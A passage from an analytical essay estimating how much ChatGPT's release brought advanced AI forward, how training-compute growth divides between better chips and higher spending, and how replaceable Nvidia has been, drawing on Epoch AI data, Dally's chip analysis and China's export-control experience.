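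Once he saw how broadly Habryka was defining AI investment, Christiano was probably happy to accept \$10 billion, which was 2–5% of the total. He guessed that a lasting increase of this size would bring AGI forward by one or two weeks, and a one-year increase by less than a week. The date-shift formula gives a similar 4–11 days for a lasting increase, if effective compute rises by 2–5% and is growing fivefold a year. Including ChatGPT's other possible effects, Christiano estimated that not releasing it would have delayed AGI by 1–4 weeks.

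Habryka estimated 8–16 weeks. Much of the gap comes from his view that money drawn in by ChatGPT would go more directly towards AGI than most AI investment does, so each dollar would count three to five times as much. He had previously guessed that a dollar spent on AI applications speeds up AGI only a tenth as much as a dollar spent on AGI research.

These two guesses are consistent only under certain conditions. Suppose a share $d$ of all AI investment goes to AGI research and the rest goes to applications. The average dollar is then worth $0.1 + 0.9d$ as much as a dollar of AGI research. If all of ChatGPT's extra money went to AGI research, the multiplier is

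$$\frac{1}{0.1+0.9d}.$$

A multiplier of 3 to 5 requires $d$ to be between 26% and 11%. Generative AI received 24% of recorded private investment in 2023, which gives a multiplier of about 3.2 if we count all of it as AGI research. That overstates AGI research, because generative AI includes image generators and writing tools. If half of the extra money ChatGPT attracted went to applications, the multiplier falls to about 1.7.

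Habryka also saw a small chance that ChatGPT had greatly intensified the race between companies, and he expected the new money to attract more. The race affected product launches, though not necessarily research. *EA and LW Forum Weekly Summary 23rd 29th Jan 23* (2023) recounts a *New York Times* report that Google was speeding up its ethics approvals and "recalibrating" how much risk it would accept.

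Habryka worried most that more companies would now compete to build AGI. He expected this to shorten the time left and make regulation harder. A commenter replied that large companies often welcome rules that hurt smaller rivals, and that a sudden run of impressive products might increase public support for regulation. If so, part of ChatGPT's effect could eventually be to slow AI down.

Christiano's estimate of his own influence was smaller still. In a footnote he added later, he made a wild guess that his work on RLHF and early language models from 2017 to 2020 had sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent and brought powerful AI closer by a few days. The two figures are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is about four days. One critic argued that if others would have developed RLHF anyway, his work had made no difference. Christiano replied that the main effect of most work in science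 and engineering is to make things happen sooner.

### Would GPT-4 have had the same effect?

Christiano's other main objection was that ChatGPT revealed progress that had already happened. Language models had improved a lot since GPT-3, but few people outside the field had noticed. ChatGPT was easy to use and had been trained for conversation, so it showed the public what the technology could do. He thought the public would have found out eventually anyway, probably from GPT-4. He therefore thought it better to ask how much investment ChatGPT had moved forward, and by how long, than to treat \$10 billion as entirely new money.

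He also expected investors to make up part of a delay by increasing spending faster afterwards, though they can't always catch up if chips and data centres take years to build.

Christiano's objection is strong because OpenAI had already trained GPT-4 before releasing ChatGPT. The *New York Times* article on ChatGPT's launch reported that OpenAI had been planning to release GPT-4 in early 2023, along with chatbots that would let people try it.

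There is some evidence on the other side. Text-davinci-003 came out just before ChatGPT and caused no comparable excitement, so a capable model wasn't enough. Several commenters in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* thought the free and convenient chat page mattered most. GPT-4 cost more to run than the model behind ChatGPT, and when OpenAI released it in March 2023, consumers had to pay \$20 a month to use it in ChatGPT. If people had first had to pay to try GPT-4, they might have taken longer to get excited.

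### Rerunning the estimate

We can combine these disagreements in one calculation. Suppose ChatGPT raised the speed of progress by a fraction $f$, and that without it something else would have done the same after a wait of $s$. The formula for a delayed boom then becomes

$$\text{date shift} = s \times \frac{f}{1+f}.$$

A first estimate uses Habryka's \$10 billion and \$350 billion, the middle of his range for total investment. If progress speeds up in proportion to spending, $f$ is about 2.9%. GPT-4 came out 104 days after ChatGPT. If GPT-4 would have had the same effect, ChatGPT brought later AI forward by $104 \times 0.029/1.029 \approx 3$ days.

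The table shows the effect of changing three assumptions. The extra money may be four times as effective as average AI investment, which is the middle of Habryka's range. There may be a 10% chance that ChatGPT set off a race that doubled the speed of progress until the substitute arrived. The 10% and the doubling are invented, because Habryka gave no figures for this. The wait for a substitute may be one or two years instead of 104 days.

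| Assumptions about money and the race | Wait of 104 days | Wait of one year | Wait of two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average money, no effect on the race | 3 days | 10 days | 20 days |
| Money four times as effective | 11 days | 37 days | 75 days |
| 10% chance of doubling the speed | 8 days | 27 days | 55 days |
| Both | 15 days | 52 days | 104 days |

The length of the wait affects the estimates most. Lengthening it from 104 days to two years multiplies every estimate by seven. Making the money more effective multiplies the first estimate by less than four, and varying the chance of a race changes it by a factor of less than three. A one-year wait matters about as much as making the money four times as effective.

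Even with both of Habryka's assumptions, the shift is only about two weeks if GPT-4 would have had the same effect as ChatGPT. That is in the middle of Christiano's range. To reach Habryka's 8–16 weeks, the wait for something else to have that effect would have to be about 13 to 26 months with both assumptions, and longer with only one.

Changing total investment affects the estimate less. With \$200 billion instead of \$350 billion, the starting estimate rises from three days to five. Assuming that progress speeds up in proportion to spending also tends to make the estimate too high, because researchers working at the same time often duplicate effort and new money can't immediately buy more chips. Christiano's figure of less than a week for one year of extra investment is lower than this formula gives, so he presumably expected diminishing returns.

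A 10% chance of doubling the speed of AI progress is only a guess, and a small chance of a much stronger race could raise the average speedup. But if GPT-4 would have set off the same race 104 days later, even an extreme response to ChatGPT could hardly have made advanced AI arrive more than 104 days sooner.

Because OpenAI planned to release GPT-4 with chatbots, a wait of three to six months is more likely than a wait of two years. Under both of Habryka's assumptions, that means ChatGPT made advanced AI arrive about two to four weeks sooner. The wait could have been longer if GPT-4 needed ChatGPT's free access to win over the public, and we have no good evidence of how investors would have reacted to GPT-4 alone.

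## How much of the growth in computing power came from better chips

Much of the money that ChatGPT and other products drew into AI paid for computing power, and how much a dollar bought depended on the hardware. Chip makers and their suppliers can therefore claim credit for part of the growth in training compute, with the rest going to the people who paid for the chips.

### Two ways to split training compute

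Training compute is the product of four quantities:

$$C = N \times p \times u \times T.$$

$N$ is the number of chips, $p$ is each chip's rated peak in operations per second, $u$ is the share of that peak it achieves in practice, and $T$ is the training time in seconds. For example, 10,000 chips with a peak of $10^{15}$ operations per second, running at 40% of that peak for 90 days, do about $3.1\times10^{25}$ FLOP, roughly one and a half times the estimate for GPT-4.

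According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the number of Google TPUs that Broadcom shipped rose by about 65% in the third quarter of 2026, but their total computing power doubled because the newer chips were faster. On a logarithmic scale, more chips accounted for 72% of the growth and better chips for 28%.

We can also split training compute by money:

$$C = \text{spending} \times \text{operations per dollar}.$$

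If using a chip costs $r$ dollars per second, a run costs $N \times T \times r$, so operations per dollar equal $p \times u / r$. The two splits therefore differ whenever the price of a chip changes. Suppose a new chip is twice as fast and costs 50% more, and a developer buys as many as before. Better chips account for all of the doubling in compute under the first split, while under the second, spending accounts for 58% ($\ln 1.5/\ln 2$) and operations per dollar for 42%.

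Both splits are correct. The first compares today's chips with the same number of slower ones, and the second compares today's purchases with what the same money would have bought before. A chip maker that charges more for faster chips gets more credit in the first comparison than in the second.

### How fast each factor has grown

Epoch AI has estimated the growth of each factor for the ten largest models by training compute at any given time. Other Epoch pages cover spending and price:

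| Factor | Growth per year | Range of estimates | Since |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.69× | 1.50–1.91 | 2018 |
| Speed per chip | 1.41× | 1.36–1.48 | 2018 |
| Training time | 1.53× | 1.37–1.71 | 2018 |
| Training time, newer estimate | 1.4× | 1.3–1.5 | 2020 |
| Share of peak speed achieved | 1.1× | 1.0–1.2 | 2018 |
| Chip performance per dollar | 1.49× | 1.36–1.66 | 2023 |
| Spending per training run | 3.5× | not given | not given |

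If we divide the growth in computing power since 2018 among its three main factors on a logarithmic scale, faster chips account for 27%, more chips for 41%, and longer training for 33%. A fourth factor, the share of their peak speed that chips reach in training, would account for about 7% if we included it, but that figure rests on only 22 models. If we count the five largest models at any time instead of the ten largest, the number of chips accounts for nearly half of the growth.

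The share of growth that comes from longer training runs will probably shrink. Epoch AI expects frontier runs to reach about nine months around 2027 and argues that longer ones would be uneconomic. A run that started later, with better chips and methods, could overtake one that had been going for a year. If training time stopped growing, fivefold annual growth in compute would fall to about 3.6-fold unless developers bought more chips to make up for it.

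Dividing the growth between spending and operations per dollar gives hardware a slightly smaller share. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, reports that training compute grows fivefold a year and training costs 3.5-fold. On those figures, spending accounts for 78% of the growth in compute and operations per dollar for 22%. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) had earlier estimated that costs grew only 2.4-fold a year since 2016. Combined with Epoch's finding that training compute has grown 4.17-fold a year since 2018, their estimate would raise the share for operations per dollar to 39%. The periods don't match, so I would treat 22–39% as a rough range.

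### The same machines, counted three ways

The study by Pilz and colleagues avoids this problem because it measures everything on the same machines. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* fits trends to 57 systems that ranked among the ten most powerful in the world when they began operating, between 2019 and early 2025. Their computing performance grew 2.5-fold a year. How much of this came from better hardware depends on what we count as buying more:

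| What buyers bought more of | Its growth per year | Growth in performance per unit | Better hardware's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 1.6× | 1.6× | 50% |
| Dollars of hardware | 1.9× | 1.32× | 30% |
| Electrical power | 2.0× | 1.34× | 30% |

Measured in dollars, hardware's share drops from 50% to 30% because each chip, together with its part of the servers and network, became about 19% more expensive every year. Pilz and colleagues expect 90% of their cost estimates to be within a factor of three of the true cost, and their data cover only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputing capacity. Across their interval for cost growth, hardware's share ranges from 19% to 36%.

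Newer data on power give similar results. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity in one data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, while its *AI data centers* reports that the record for power has doubled every ten. More computing per watt therefore accounts for 30% of the growth in capacity. At OpenAI, data-centre power tripled in both 2024 and 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that computing power grew about fourfold a year, so more computing per watt accounts for 21% of the growth there.

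Which measure of chip improvement to use depends on what was scarce. If a developer had a fixed budget, its loss from worse chips would depend on operations per dollar. With a fixed number of chips, speed per chip would matter more, and with a fixed supply of electricity, operations per watt would matter most.

### Improvement in jumps

Hardware has improved unevenly, which an average growth rate doesn't show. In a study of the chips sold each quarter, Epoch AI found that performance per dollar rose by only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation.

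Adding up the quarterly figures in that study shows that the contribution of better value varied widely between years. From 2023 to 2024, spending on AI chips rose 3.1-fold and performance per dollar rose 23%, so better value accounted for only 15% of the growth in computing power sold. From 2024 to 2025, spending rose 1.6-fold and performance per dollar rose 91%, so better value accounted for 57%. Looking only at the first year after ChatGPT would therefore suggest that nearly all the growth came from higher spending.

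The measure also combines engineering with pricing. Nvidia's GB300, a Blackwell chip, has about 200 times the performance of its P100 from 2016 but costs about 5.5 times as much after inflation, so a dollar buys 37 times as much performance. On a logarithmic scale, 68% of the performance improvement reached buyers as better value, and the higher price offset the other 32%. Part of that price covers more expensive components and part is profit. Google's TPU v6e appears to offer about two and a half times as much performance per dollar as the GB300, but Epoch AI counts what Google pays its manufacturing partners, whereas the GB300's price includes Nvidia's profit.

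Buyers shouldn't get all the credit for the effect of higher spending either. If manufacturers had been unable to increase production, the extra money would mostly have raised prices. Quarterly spending on Nvidia's H100 and the similar H200 rose from under \$2 billion in early 2023 to \$23 billion in late 2024, yet the H100's estimated price fell from \$30,000 to \$28,000. The factories that met this demand helped to raise $N$ as well as $p$.

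Better chips also benefit more developers than extra spending does. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, treat hardware improvements as shared by all developers, while growing investment helps only those who can afford it. At the rates in the first table, a developer with a constant budget would get about five times as much computing power after four years, while one whose spending grew 3.5-fold a year would get about 740 times as much. Spending therefore did more than better chips to advance the largest models, although better chips did a lot to spread AI.

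### A thousandfold gain in ten years

The best-known account of why chips got faster comes from Nvidia's chief scientist, Bill Dally (2023), in *Hardware for Deep Learning*. He compared Nvidia's K20X, a chip from 2012 that could do 3.94 trillion operations per second, with the H100, which could do 4,000 trillion. A later version of the slides, from the US National Academies, adds the B200 at 20,000 trillion:

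| Source of the gain | K20X to H100 | Log share | K20X to B200 | Log share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number formats | 16× | 40% | 32× | 41% |
| Complex instructions | 12.5× | 37% | 12.5× | 30% |
| Manufacturing process | 2.5× | 13% | 3× | 13% |
| Sparsity | 2× | 10% | 2× | 8% |
| Larger chip area | | | 2× | 8% |
| Together | 1,000× | 100% | 4,800× | 100% |

*Number formats* are the ways a chip stores numbers. The K20X used 32 bits (binary digits) for each number, and the H100 can use 8. Shorter numbers take up less memory and need smaller circuits. By Dally's figures, multiplying two 32-bit whole numbers takes 3.1 picojoules of energy, 15.5 times the 0.2 needed for two 8-bit ones, which is consistent with his factor of 16.

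*Complex instructions* each perform many operations. A chip has to fetch and decode an instruction before carrying it out, which Dally estimates takes 20 times the energy of a single 16-bit multiplication and addition. One instruction that multiplies two small blocks of numbers does many of these operations, so fetching and decoding it takes only 22% as much energy as the operations themselves. Total energy per multiplication and addition drops about 17-fold, which makes a 12.5-fold gain plausible.

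The manufacturing process determines how small the transistors are. Process names went from 28 to 5 nanometres over the period. *Sparsity* means skipping multiplications by zero, which Nvidia's chips can do when two of every four numbers in a model are zero.

### What the thousandfold gain leaves out

The arithmetic is right, but the figure is for peak speed when running a finished model rather than training one. It includes a doubling from sparsity, which most training doesn't use and which both Pilz and colleagues and Epoch AI leave out when they compare chips. Without that doubling, the gain is about 500-fold.

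Many developers also trained with 16-bit numbers for most of this period. In that format, the H100 does about 1,000 trillion operations per second, only 250 times the K20X's speed. Nvidia had already reached a 32-fold gain by 2017 with the V100, its first chip with the block-multiplying instructions. Speed grew another eightfold over the next five years, or about 1.5-fold a year. This is close to the yearly growth that Epoch (1.41-fold) and Pilz and colleagues (1.6-fold) measured, and far below the yearly doubling that a thousandfold gain in a decade implies.

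The credit for number formats also depends on how it is measured. Slides from an earlier Dally talk hosted by the ACM, a society for computer scientists, list the A100 at 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second and 624 trillion 8-bit ones. Halving the length of the numbers doubled the chip's speed, so by this measure going from 32 bits to 8 would make a chip four times as fast instead of 16 times. Number formats would then get 20% of the credit instead of 40%, and the difference would go to engineers who found room for more circuits.

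An outside estimate is closer to Dally's version. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* estimates that lower-precision formats improved the power efficiency of training eightfold over ten years, and that more efficient hardware improved it twelvefold. Formats account for 46% of the combined improvement on a logarithmic scale. This estimate measures power instead of speed, but it suggests that Dally was right to treat number formats as a major part of the gain.

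Nvidia designs its chips but pays other companies to make them, so it has an interest in crediting design over manufacturing. Nvidia's *Heeding Huang's Law* credits its research team of more than 300 people with helping to deliver the thousandfold gain, and Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Outlines Jensen 'Huang's Law' of Computing* reports Dally's view that smaller transistors had little impact.

### Who was behind each part

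Nvidia's designers built circuits for short number formats, but training with them also required new methods. A 16-bit number has only about three significant digits. If a parameter is 1 and a training step should raise it by 0.0004, the result rounds back to 1 and the step has no effect. In 2017, researchers at Baidu and Nvidia solved this by doing most of the arithmetic in 16 bits while keeping a 32-bit copy of every parameter. They also multiplied very small numbers by a constant so that they would not round to zero.

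Google later designed a 16-bit format that covers a much wider range of sizes than the standard one, and DeepSeek published a method for doing much of DeepSeek-V3's training in 8 bits. Chip designers therefore share credit for the gain from number formats with researchers, many of whom worked for Nvidia's customers. Growth accounting nevertheless records the gain under compute, because it counts an 8-bit operation the same as a 32-bit one.

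The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures Nvidia's leading chips, and the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the patterns on them. ASML is the only supplier of machines that use extreme ultraviolet light. TSMC needed these machines to make the H100 but not the A100, so they can't explain the whole gain from smaller transistors.

Memory makers hardly appear in Dally's breakdown because peak speed is calculated as if the numbers were already where the chip needs them. By his figures, though, reading a 32-bit number from ordinary external memory takes 640 picojoules, about 170 times as much energy as multiplying it. Without the fast memory made mainly by SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, an AI chip would spend most of its time waiting for data.

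What chips achieve in use depends on memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic speed. Epoch AI's index of the world's capacity to run AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks, takes account of all three. The index grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing power, which measures arithmetic alone, grew 2.6-fold. As a rough estimate, arithmetic explains 63% of the index's growth on a logarithmic scale. This estimate applies to using models, and arithmetic tends to matter more in training them.

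Network engineers made it possible to buy more chips and get more training out of them. Dally estimates that it takes 20 of Nvidia's chips just to hold one copy of GPT-4's parameters, and a training run uses many copies that must keep exchanging results. With slow connections, a larger $N$ would have meant a smaller $u$. Part of the 41% credited to the number of chips therefore belongs to the people who designed the connections, although Cottier and colleagues put the network between servers at only 9–13% of training costs.

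Software can also raise $u$ on chips that developers already own. Dally reports that software alone raised the A100's performance by up to 2.5-fold over two and a half years. Performance rose by up to 6.7-fold over the same period for developers who moved to the H100. If both figures refer to the same task, software accounts for almost half of the larger gain. These are Nvidia's best results on standard tests, and $u$ grew much more slowly among real models, which suggests that most developers gained less.

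### Whether the rest depended on smaller transistors

The manufacturing process probably contributed more than a factor of 2.5. Otherwise, an H100 built with the technology of 2012 would still have been 400 times as fast as the K20X, which is hard to believe. The K20X had about 7 billion transistors and the H100 has 80 billion, so at the old density the H100 would have needed several times the largest area that a chip-printing machine can expose at once.

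Google built its first TPU for running models and began using it in 2015. It was made on a 28-nanometre process, like the K20X, but used 8-bit numbers and had a large block of circuits for multiplying matrices. It therefore had early versions of the two largest items on Dally's list without the smaller transistors. It could do 92 trillion operations per second, 23 times as many as the K20X. Per unit of chip area, it could do about 40 times as many, well short of the factor of 200 that Dally's figures imply for number formats and instructions together.

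The H100 without sparsity is 500 times as fast as the K20X, which leaves a factor of about 12 for everything that came after the first TPU. If smaller transistors produced that whole factor of 12, their share of the total gain would be around 40%, compared with the 15% that Dally's figures give without sparsity. The true share is probably in between, since the TPU was a first attempt and later designers would have improved on it even at 28 nanometres.

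Part of the remaining gain seems to have depended on the small gain from better manufacturing processes. Smaller transistors gave designers room for the circuits that number formats and complex instructions made worthwhile, and Dally credits that joint gain to the designs in his breakdown. At his rate of a doubling every year, losing a factor of 2.5 would have delayed chips by 1.3 years, and losing a factor of 12 by about 3.6 years. Developers could have partly compensated by buying more of the older chips, but they would have needed far more electricity to run them.

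## Would AI have advanced as fast without Nvidia?

The answer depends on when we imagine Nvidia disappearing. If it had vanished in 2006, researchers might have waited years for an easy way to run their programs on graphics chips. If it had vanished in 2022, they would have lost their main hardware supplier just before demand took off, though Google already had its own chips. If it vanished today, rivals that ship more than a third of the world's new AI computing power would remain.

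### Games, CUDA and two graphics cards

Nvidia began in 1993 as a designer of graphics chips for personal computers. To draw one frame of a video game, a computer must calculate the colours of many pixels, and it can do most of these calculations in parallel. A graphics processing unit (GPU) therefore has many small arithmetic circuits, while an ordinary processor has a few fast ones. Training a neural network also consists mostly of multiplications that can run in parallel, so gamers were paying for hardware that happened to suit AI long before AI developers could have paid for it themselves.

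At first, scientists who wanted to use a GPU had to write their calculations as graphics operations, for example by storing numbers as the colours of an image. Nvidia's CUDA software, announced in November 2006, let them write fairly ordinary programs. It worked on cheap gaming cards as well as professional ones, so a student could try it at home. In 2009 Rajat Raina, Anand Madhavan and Andrew Ng at Stanford reported that a GPU trained some neural networks up to 70 times as fast as an ordinary processor.

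The best-known result came in 2012, when Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton at the University of Toronto trained AlexNet, a network that recognises objects in photographs, on two Nvidia GTX 580 gaming cards. Training took five to six days. In that year's ImageNet contest, AlexNet had an error rate of 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. Much of the field soon switched to neural networks.

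Both a consumer product and a supplier deserve credit for AlexNet's success. Without video games, there would have been no mass market for the graphics chips it was trained on, and three academics would have found those chips much harder to use without Nvidia's CUDA software. Gaming revenue continued to fund Nvidia's research for years. In the financial year ending in January 2016, Nvidia earned about \$2.8 billion from gaming and \$339 million from data centres.

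Gamers were probably harder to replace than Nvidia. Nvidia had a strong competitor in ATI, which AMD bought in 2006, and gamers would have supported ATI if Nvidia had never existed. AMD's Radeon HD 6970 came out a month after Nvidia's GTX 580 and had a higher peak speed, 2.7 trillion operations per second compared with 1.6 trillion, but AMD lacked software as convenient as CUDA. Without gamers, both companies would have had to rely on much smaller markets, such as engineering design.

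Ordinary processors were another possible substitute, but people disagreed about how much slower they were. Engineers at Intel, which sold such processors, argued in 2010 that a GPU was only about 2.5 times as fast on average if programmers made proper use of both. At that ratio, AlexNet would have taken two weeks to train on two ordinary processors. At Stanford's ratio of 70, it would have taken more than a year. Neither group tested AlexNet or the GTX 580, so the actual slowdown could be almost anywhere between those ratios. Researchers also need many trial runs to find a design that works, so a slowdown that is tolerable for one run can make a whole project impractical.

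Google had enough ordinary processors to train large neural networks without GPUs. In 2012 its researchers trained one on 1,000 machines with 16,000 processor cores. A year later, a Stanford group trained a network of similar size on three machines with GPUs. Google would therefore have adopted neural networks without Nvidia, but a university laboratory might have had to wait for AMD or someone else to write better GPU software.

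A reasonable guess is that Nvidia's absence would have delayed the whole field by one to three years. Later AI would have been set back by less than the full delay. For example, with the invented growth rates used above for OpenAI, twofold a year before the breakthrough and fivefold after it, a two-year delay would have set later AI back by about 14 months.

### Who else makes the chips now

Google's TPU is the strongest substitute for Nvidia's chips today. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia's rivals, from AMD to Google* cites Epoch's estimates that Nvidia supplied 62.5% of the AI computing power that major chipmakers shipped between April and June 2026, and Google 25.4%. AMD, Amazon, Huawei and others supplied the remaining 12%.

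Nvidia looks far more dominant in sales. The Indian Express' *Amazon and Google eat into Nvidia's AI chip supremacy* gives it 92% of the market for AI chips, with revenue approaching \$200 billion in 2025. The periods differ, but much of the gap is probably due to Google, which uses many of its TPUs itself and doesn't pay Nvidia's profit margin on them.

Nvidia's share also depends on what the chips are for. According to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian report on Epoch's data, Nvidia's Blackwell generation provided about half of the peak computing power of all AI chips sold by mid-2026, but 73% of the capacity to run AI agents. Blackwell's memory and connections are especially useful for agents. Epoch calculated this capacity, though, and when it checked one model on a GB300, actual output was about half the calculated amount.

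Developers have trained frontier models without Nvidia. Google trained PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model, on 6,144 TPUs in 2022, months before ChatGPT came out. It also used TPUs to train Gemini 3 Pro, which set a record on Epoch's index in November 2025. Anthropic rents TPUs and, according to Hindustan Times, lists Amazon's Trainium among the four kinds of chip it runs on. Losing Nvidia would hurt OpenAI much more, since it mostly uses Nvidia chips, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*.

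The TPU is weaker evidence about what would have happened if Nvidia had never existed. Google began designing it in 2013, after neural networks had proved useful, partly through work done on Nvidia's hardware. Even in 2017, the Google researchers who invented the Transformer trained it on eight Nvidia GPUs.

### How much others would have replaced

Removing 62.5% of new computing power would leave 37.5%, but only if nobody filled any of the gap. The date-shift formula shows how much the answer depends on that. Suppose the loss is lasting, that it reduces frontier training runs in proportion, and that effective compute grows fivefold a year:

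| Part of Nvidia's supply that others replace | Computing power left | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.5% | 7.3 months |
| Half | 69% | 2.8 months |
| Three-quarters | 84% | 39 days |
| Nine-tenths | 94% | 15 days |

The first row is surely too pessimistic if the world had had several years to adjust. Nvidia's customers would still have had their money, its engineers would have worked elsewhere, and rival designers would have had a reason to expand. Hindustan Times reports that AMD's data-centre revenue reached a record \$8.5 billion in the third quarter of 2026, while Nvidia's was \$89 billion in the quarter that ended in July. AMD's small share is therefore a poor guide to how much it would have sold if Nvidia's customers had needed another supplier.

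A less efficient chipmaker could also have matched Nvidia's prices by accepting a lower profit margin. Epoch AI estimates that a B200 costs about \$6,400 to make, and that Nvidia keeps 75–80% of the price as gross margin. At 75%, the price is \$25,600. A rival that spent twice as much to produce the same computing power, but kept only 50%, would charge the same price. Without Nvidia to compete with, though, the rival might well have charged more.

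Competition also affects how good the rivals' chips are. ABC News' *Fallout from the Nvidia scandal may dampen the exuberance* (2026) quotes an industry executive who says Nvidia brings out a better chip each time a competitor catches up. Chasing a fast leader may make rivals improve faster, so the chips that AMD and Google sell today could be better than the ones they would have designed without Nvidia.

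### The cost of switching

Switching to another supplier's chips takes work even when they are fast enough. Nvidia's CUDA now includes large libraries of ready-made code for common calculations, and most AI software relies on them directly or indirectly. A developer that switches has to replace or adapt that code, tune it for the new chips and find the new bugs.

In 2024, the research firm SemiAnalysis compared AMD's MI300X with Nvidia's H100. According to the chips' specifications, AMD's was about 32% faster at 16-bit arithmetic. But in a standard matrix multiplication test, it reached about 620 trillion operations per second, 14% fewer than the H100's roughly 720 trillion. SemiAnalysis blamed AMD's software and said that getting the chip to train models properly had taken a lot of debugging.

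Running several kinds of chip can also cause trouble after a model is finished. In September 2025 Anthropic traced a decline in the quality of Claude's answers partly to a fault in the software that prepares programs for TPUs. Such problems have not stopped Anthropic or Google from using several kinds of chip, because they can afford specialists, but a small laboratory has more reason to stay with Nvidia.

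The difficulty of leaving Nvidia in 2026 is weak evidence of how much progress has depended on its existence since 2006. Leaving is hard because thousands of programmers have spent almost two decades writing for CUDA. That would matter a great deal if Nvidia suddenly disappeared, but much less if it had never existed, because many of those programmers would have written for other chips and Nvidia's competitors would now have the same advantage.

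### A shortage that Nvidia shared

In 2023 developers wanted more H100s than they could buy. Nvidia's revenue from AI chips and servers still grew from \$11.3 billion in the financial year ending January 2023 to \$38.9 billion in the next one, according to Epoch AI. The shortage is good evidence that a lack of computing power was holding developers back, but it doesn't show that only Nvidia could have relieved it.

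The cause of the AI chip shortage suggests that Nvidia's competitors could have produced more chips in its absence. In September 2023, TSMC's chairman, Mark Liu, said the company was short of capacity for advanced packaging, the step that joins a processor to its fast memory, and could meet only about 80% of customers' needs. AMD's and Google's AI chips need similar packaging, so they could have used the capacity that went to Nvidia.

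TSMC also supplies Nvidia's rivals, Hindustan Times reports. Broadcom, which does part of the design work on TPUs, orders them from TSMC, according to Epoch AI. If several chip designers depend on one manufacturer, any one of them is easier to replace than the manufacturer. Removing TSMC in 2023 would have stopped both Nvidia and most of its competitors.

The freed capacity would not have been useful immediately, because a new AI chip takes years to design. AMD launched the MI300X only in December 2023, so it could have filled little of the gap that year. A sudden exit by Nvidia in early 2023 would therefore have hurt much more than its absence since 2015, because in that case rivals would have had time to prepare and could have ordered their own packaging.

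Nvidia may also have increased the supply of chips and memory it drew on. Its huge orders gave TSMC and the memory makers a reason to build more factories, which might have seemed riskier if the orders had come from several smaller customers. How much this mattered depends on whether Google, Microsoft and Amazon would have placed similar orders themselves. They had the money, but they might not have committed it as early.

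Memory and electricity have since become serious limits. SK Hynix, which Hindustan Times names as Nvidia's main supplier of high-bandwidth memory, said in October 2025 that customers had already taken all the memory it could make in 2026. The next month, Microsoft's chief executive Satya Nadella said his company might have chips it could not plug in because it lacked powered buildings for them.

A memory shortage works like the packaging shortage, since without Nvidia its rivals could use the memory it would have bought. A power shortage is different, because there is no spare electricity to run more of a rival's less efficient chips. Nvidia's contribution then depends on how much more computation its chips do per watt. That advantage is large compared with an older GPU but may be quite small compared with Google's latest TPU.

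### China under export controls

China is the closest thing to a test of how AI advances without Nvidia's best chips. In October 2022, the United States banned exports to China of chips that combined high speed with fast connections to other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which had slower connections. Epoch AI estimates that these made up about 20% of Nvidia's AI chip sales until the US banned them too in October 2023. Nvidia then designed the much weaker H20, but the US stopped its sale to China in April 2025.

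Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's computing power at the end of 2025, and that their share had fallen over time. Google alone owned about 25%, and the five largest American cloud and internet companies owned more than 70%.

Epoch estimated in January 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen months. A 14-fold shortage of computing power would correspond to a much longer lag, about 20 months, if computing power grows fivefold a year.

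Part of the explanation is that the American total includes chips that aren't used for frontier models. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), the leading developers use less than half of the world's AI computing power. The other part is imitation. Chinese developers can read American research and study American products, and OpenAI and Anthropic accuse some of them of training on the answers of American models.

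The seven-month lag is a misleading estimate of the delay in a world without Nvidia, because Chinese developers were following advances that American companies made with Nvidia's chips. If nobody had had those chips, Chinese developers would have had less to imitate.

The controls are also harsher than the loss of one supplier. They cover AMD's best chips too, and they prevent Chinese designers from having advanced AI chips made at TSMC. China's chip factories can't buy ASML's most advanced machines. An American developer without Nvidia could still turn to any of these companies, so the Chinese experience may exaggerate how badly the world needed Nvidia, though imitation biases it in the other direction. Chinese models also lagged behind American ones before the controls, so the controls can't explain the whole gap.

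China offers more direct evidence of how replaceable Nvidia is, because Huawei has partly replaced it there. Epoch AI found that after official exports to China paused, Huawei overtook Nvidia as the country's largest source of AI computing power, at least by rated speed. But China's share of the world total still fell despite Huawei's growth. The *Financial Times* reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train its next model on Huawei's chips, run into persistent technical problems, and gone back to Nvidia's for training while using Huawei's to run the model.

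### What DeepSeek's efficiency can show

DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. The H800 does arithmetic as fast as the H100, but its direct connections to neighbouring chips are less than half as fast. DeepSeek's engineers arranged the training so that chips exchanged results while calculating, and reserved 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip to manage the traffic.

The slower connections took up at most roughly 15% of DeepSeek's arithmetic capacity, assuming an unrestricted chip would have needed none of the 20 units. At fivefold growth a year, that is a delay of about five weeks. This doesn't count the engineers' time, which they might otherwise have spent improving the model.

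DeepSeek's workarounds resemble the canals that Fogel thought Americans would have dug without railroads. They suggest that skilled people can get around a moderate handicap, but they are much weaker evidence about what happens when there are too few chips of any kind. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that money had never been the company's real problem, but the ban on advanced chips was.

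It is also unclear how much of the efficiency work the controls caused. V3 uses only a small part of its network for each token, which would save any developer money, and Google had published models of this kind before the controls. DeepSeek also published its methods, so American developers could use them on better chips. The controls may therefore have slowed Chinese developers while slightly speeding up their competitors.

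Three further sources of chips blur the comparison:

- *Smuggling.* Epoch AI cites an estimate by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist that smugglers moved more than 100,000 Nvidia A100s and H100s into China in 2024. This would add at most about a tenth to the million or so H100s' worth that Chinese companies officially owned at the end of 2025. It is still enough chips for almost fifty clusters the size of the one that trained V3.
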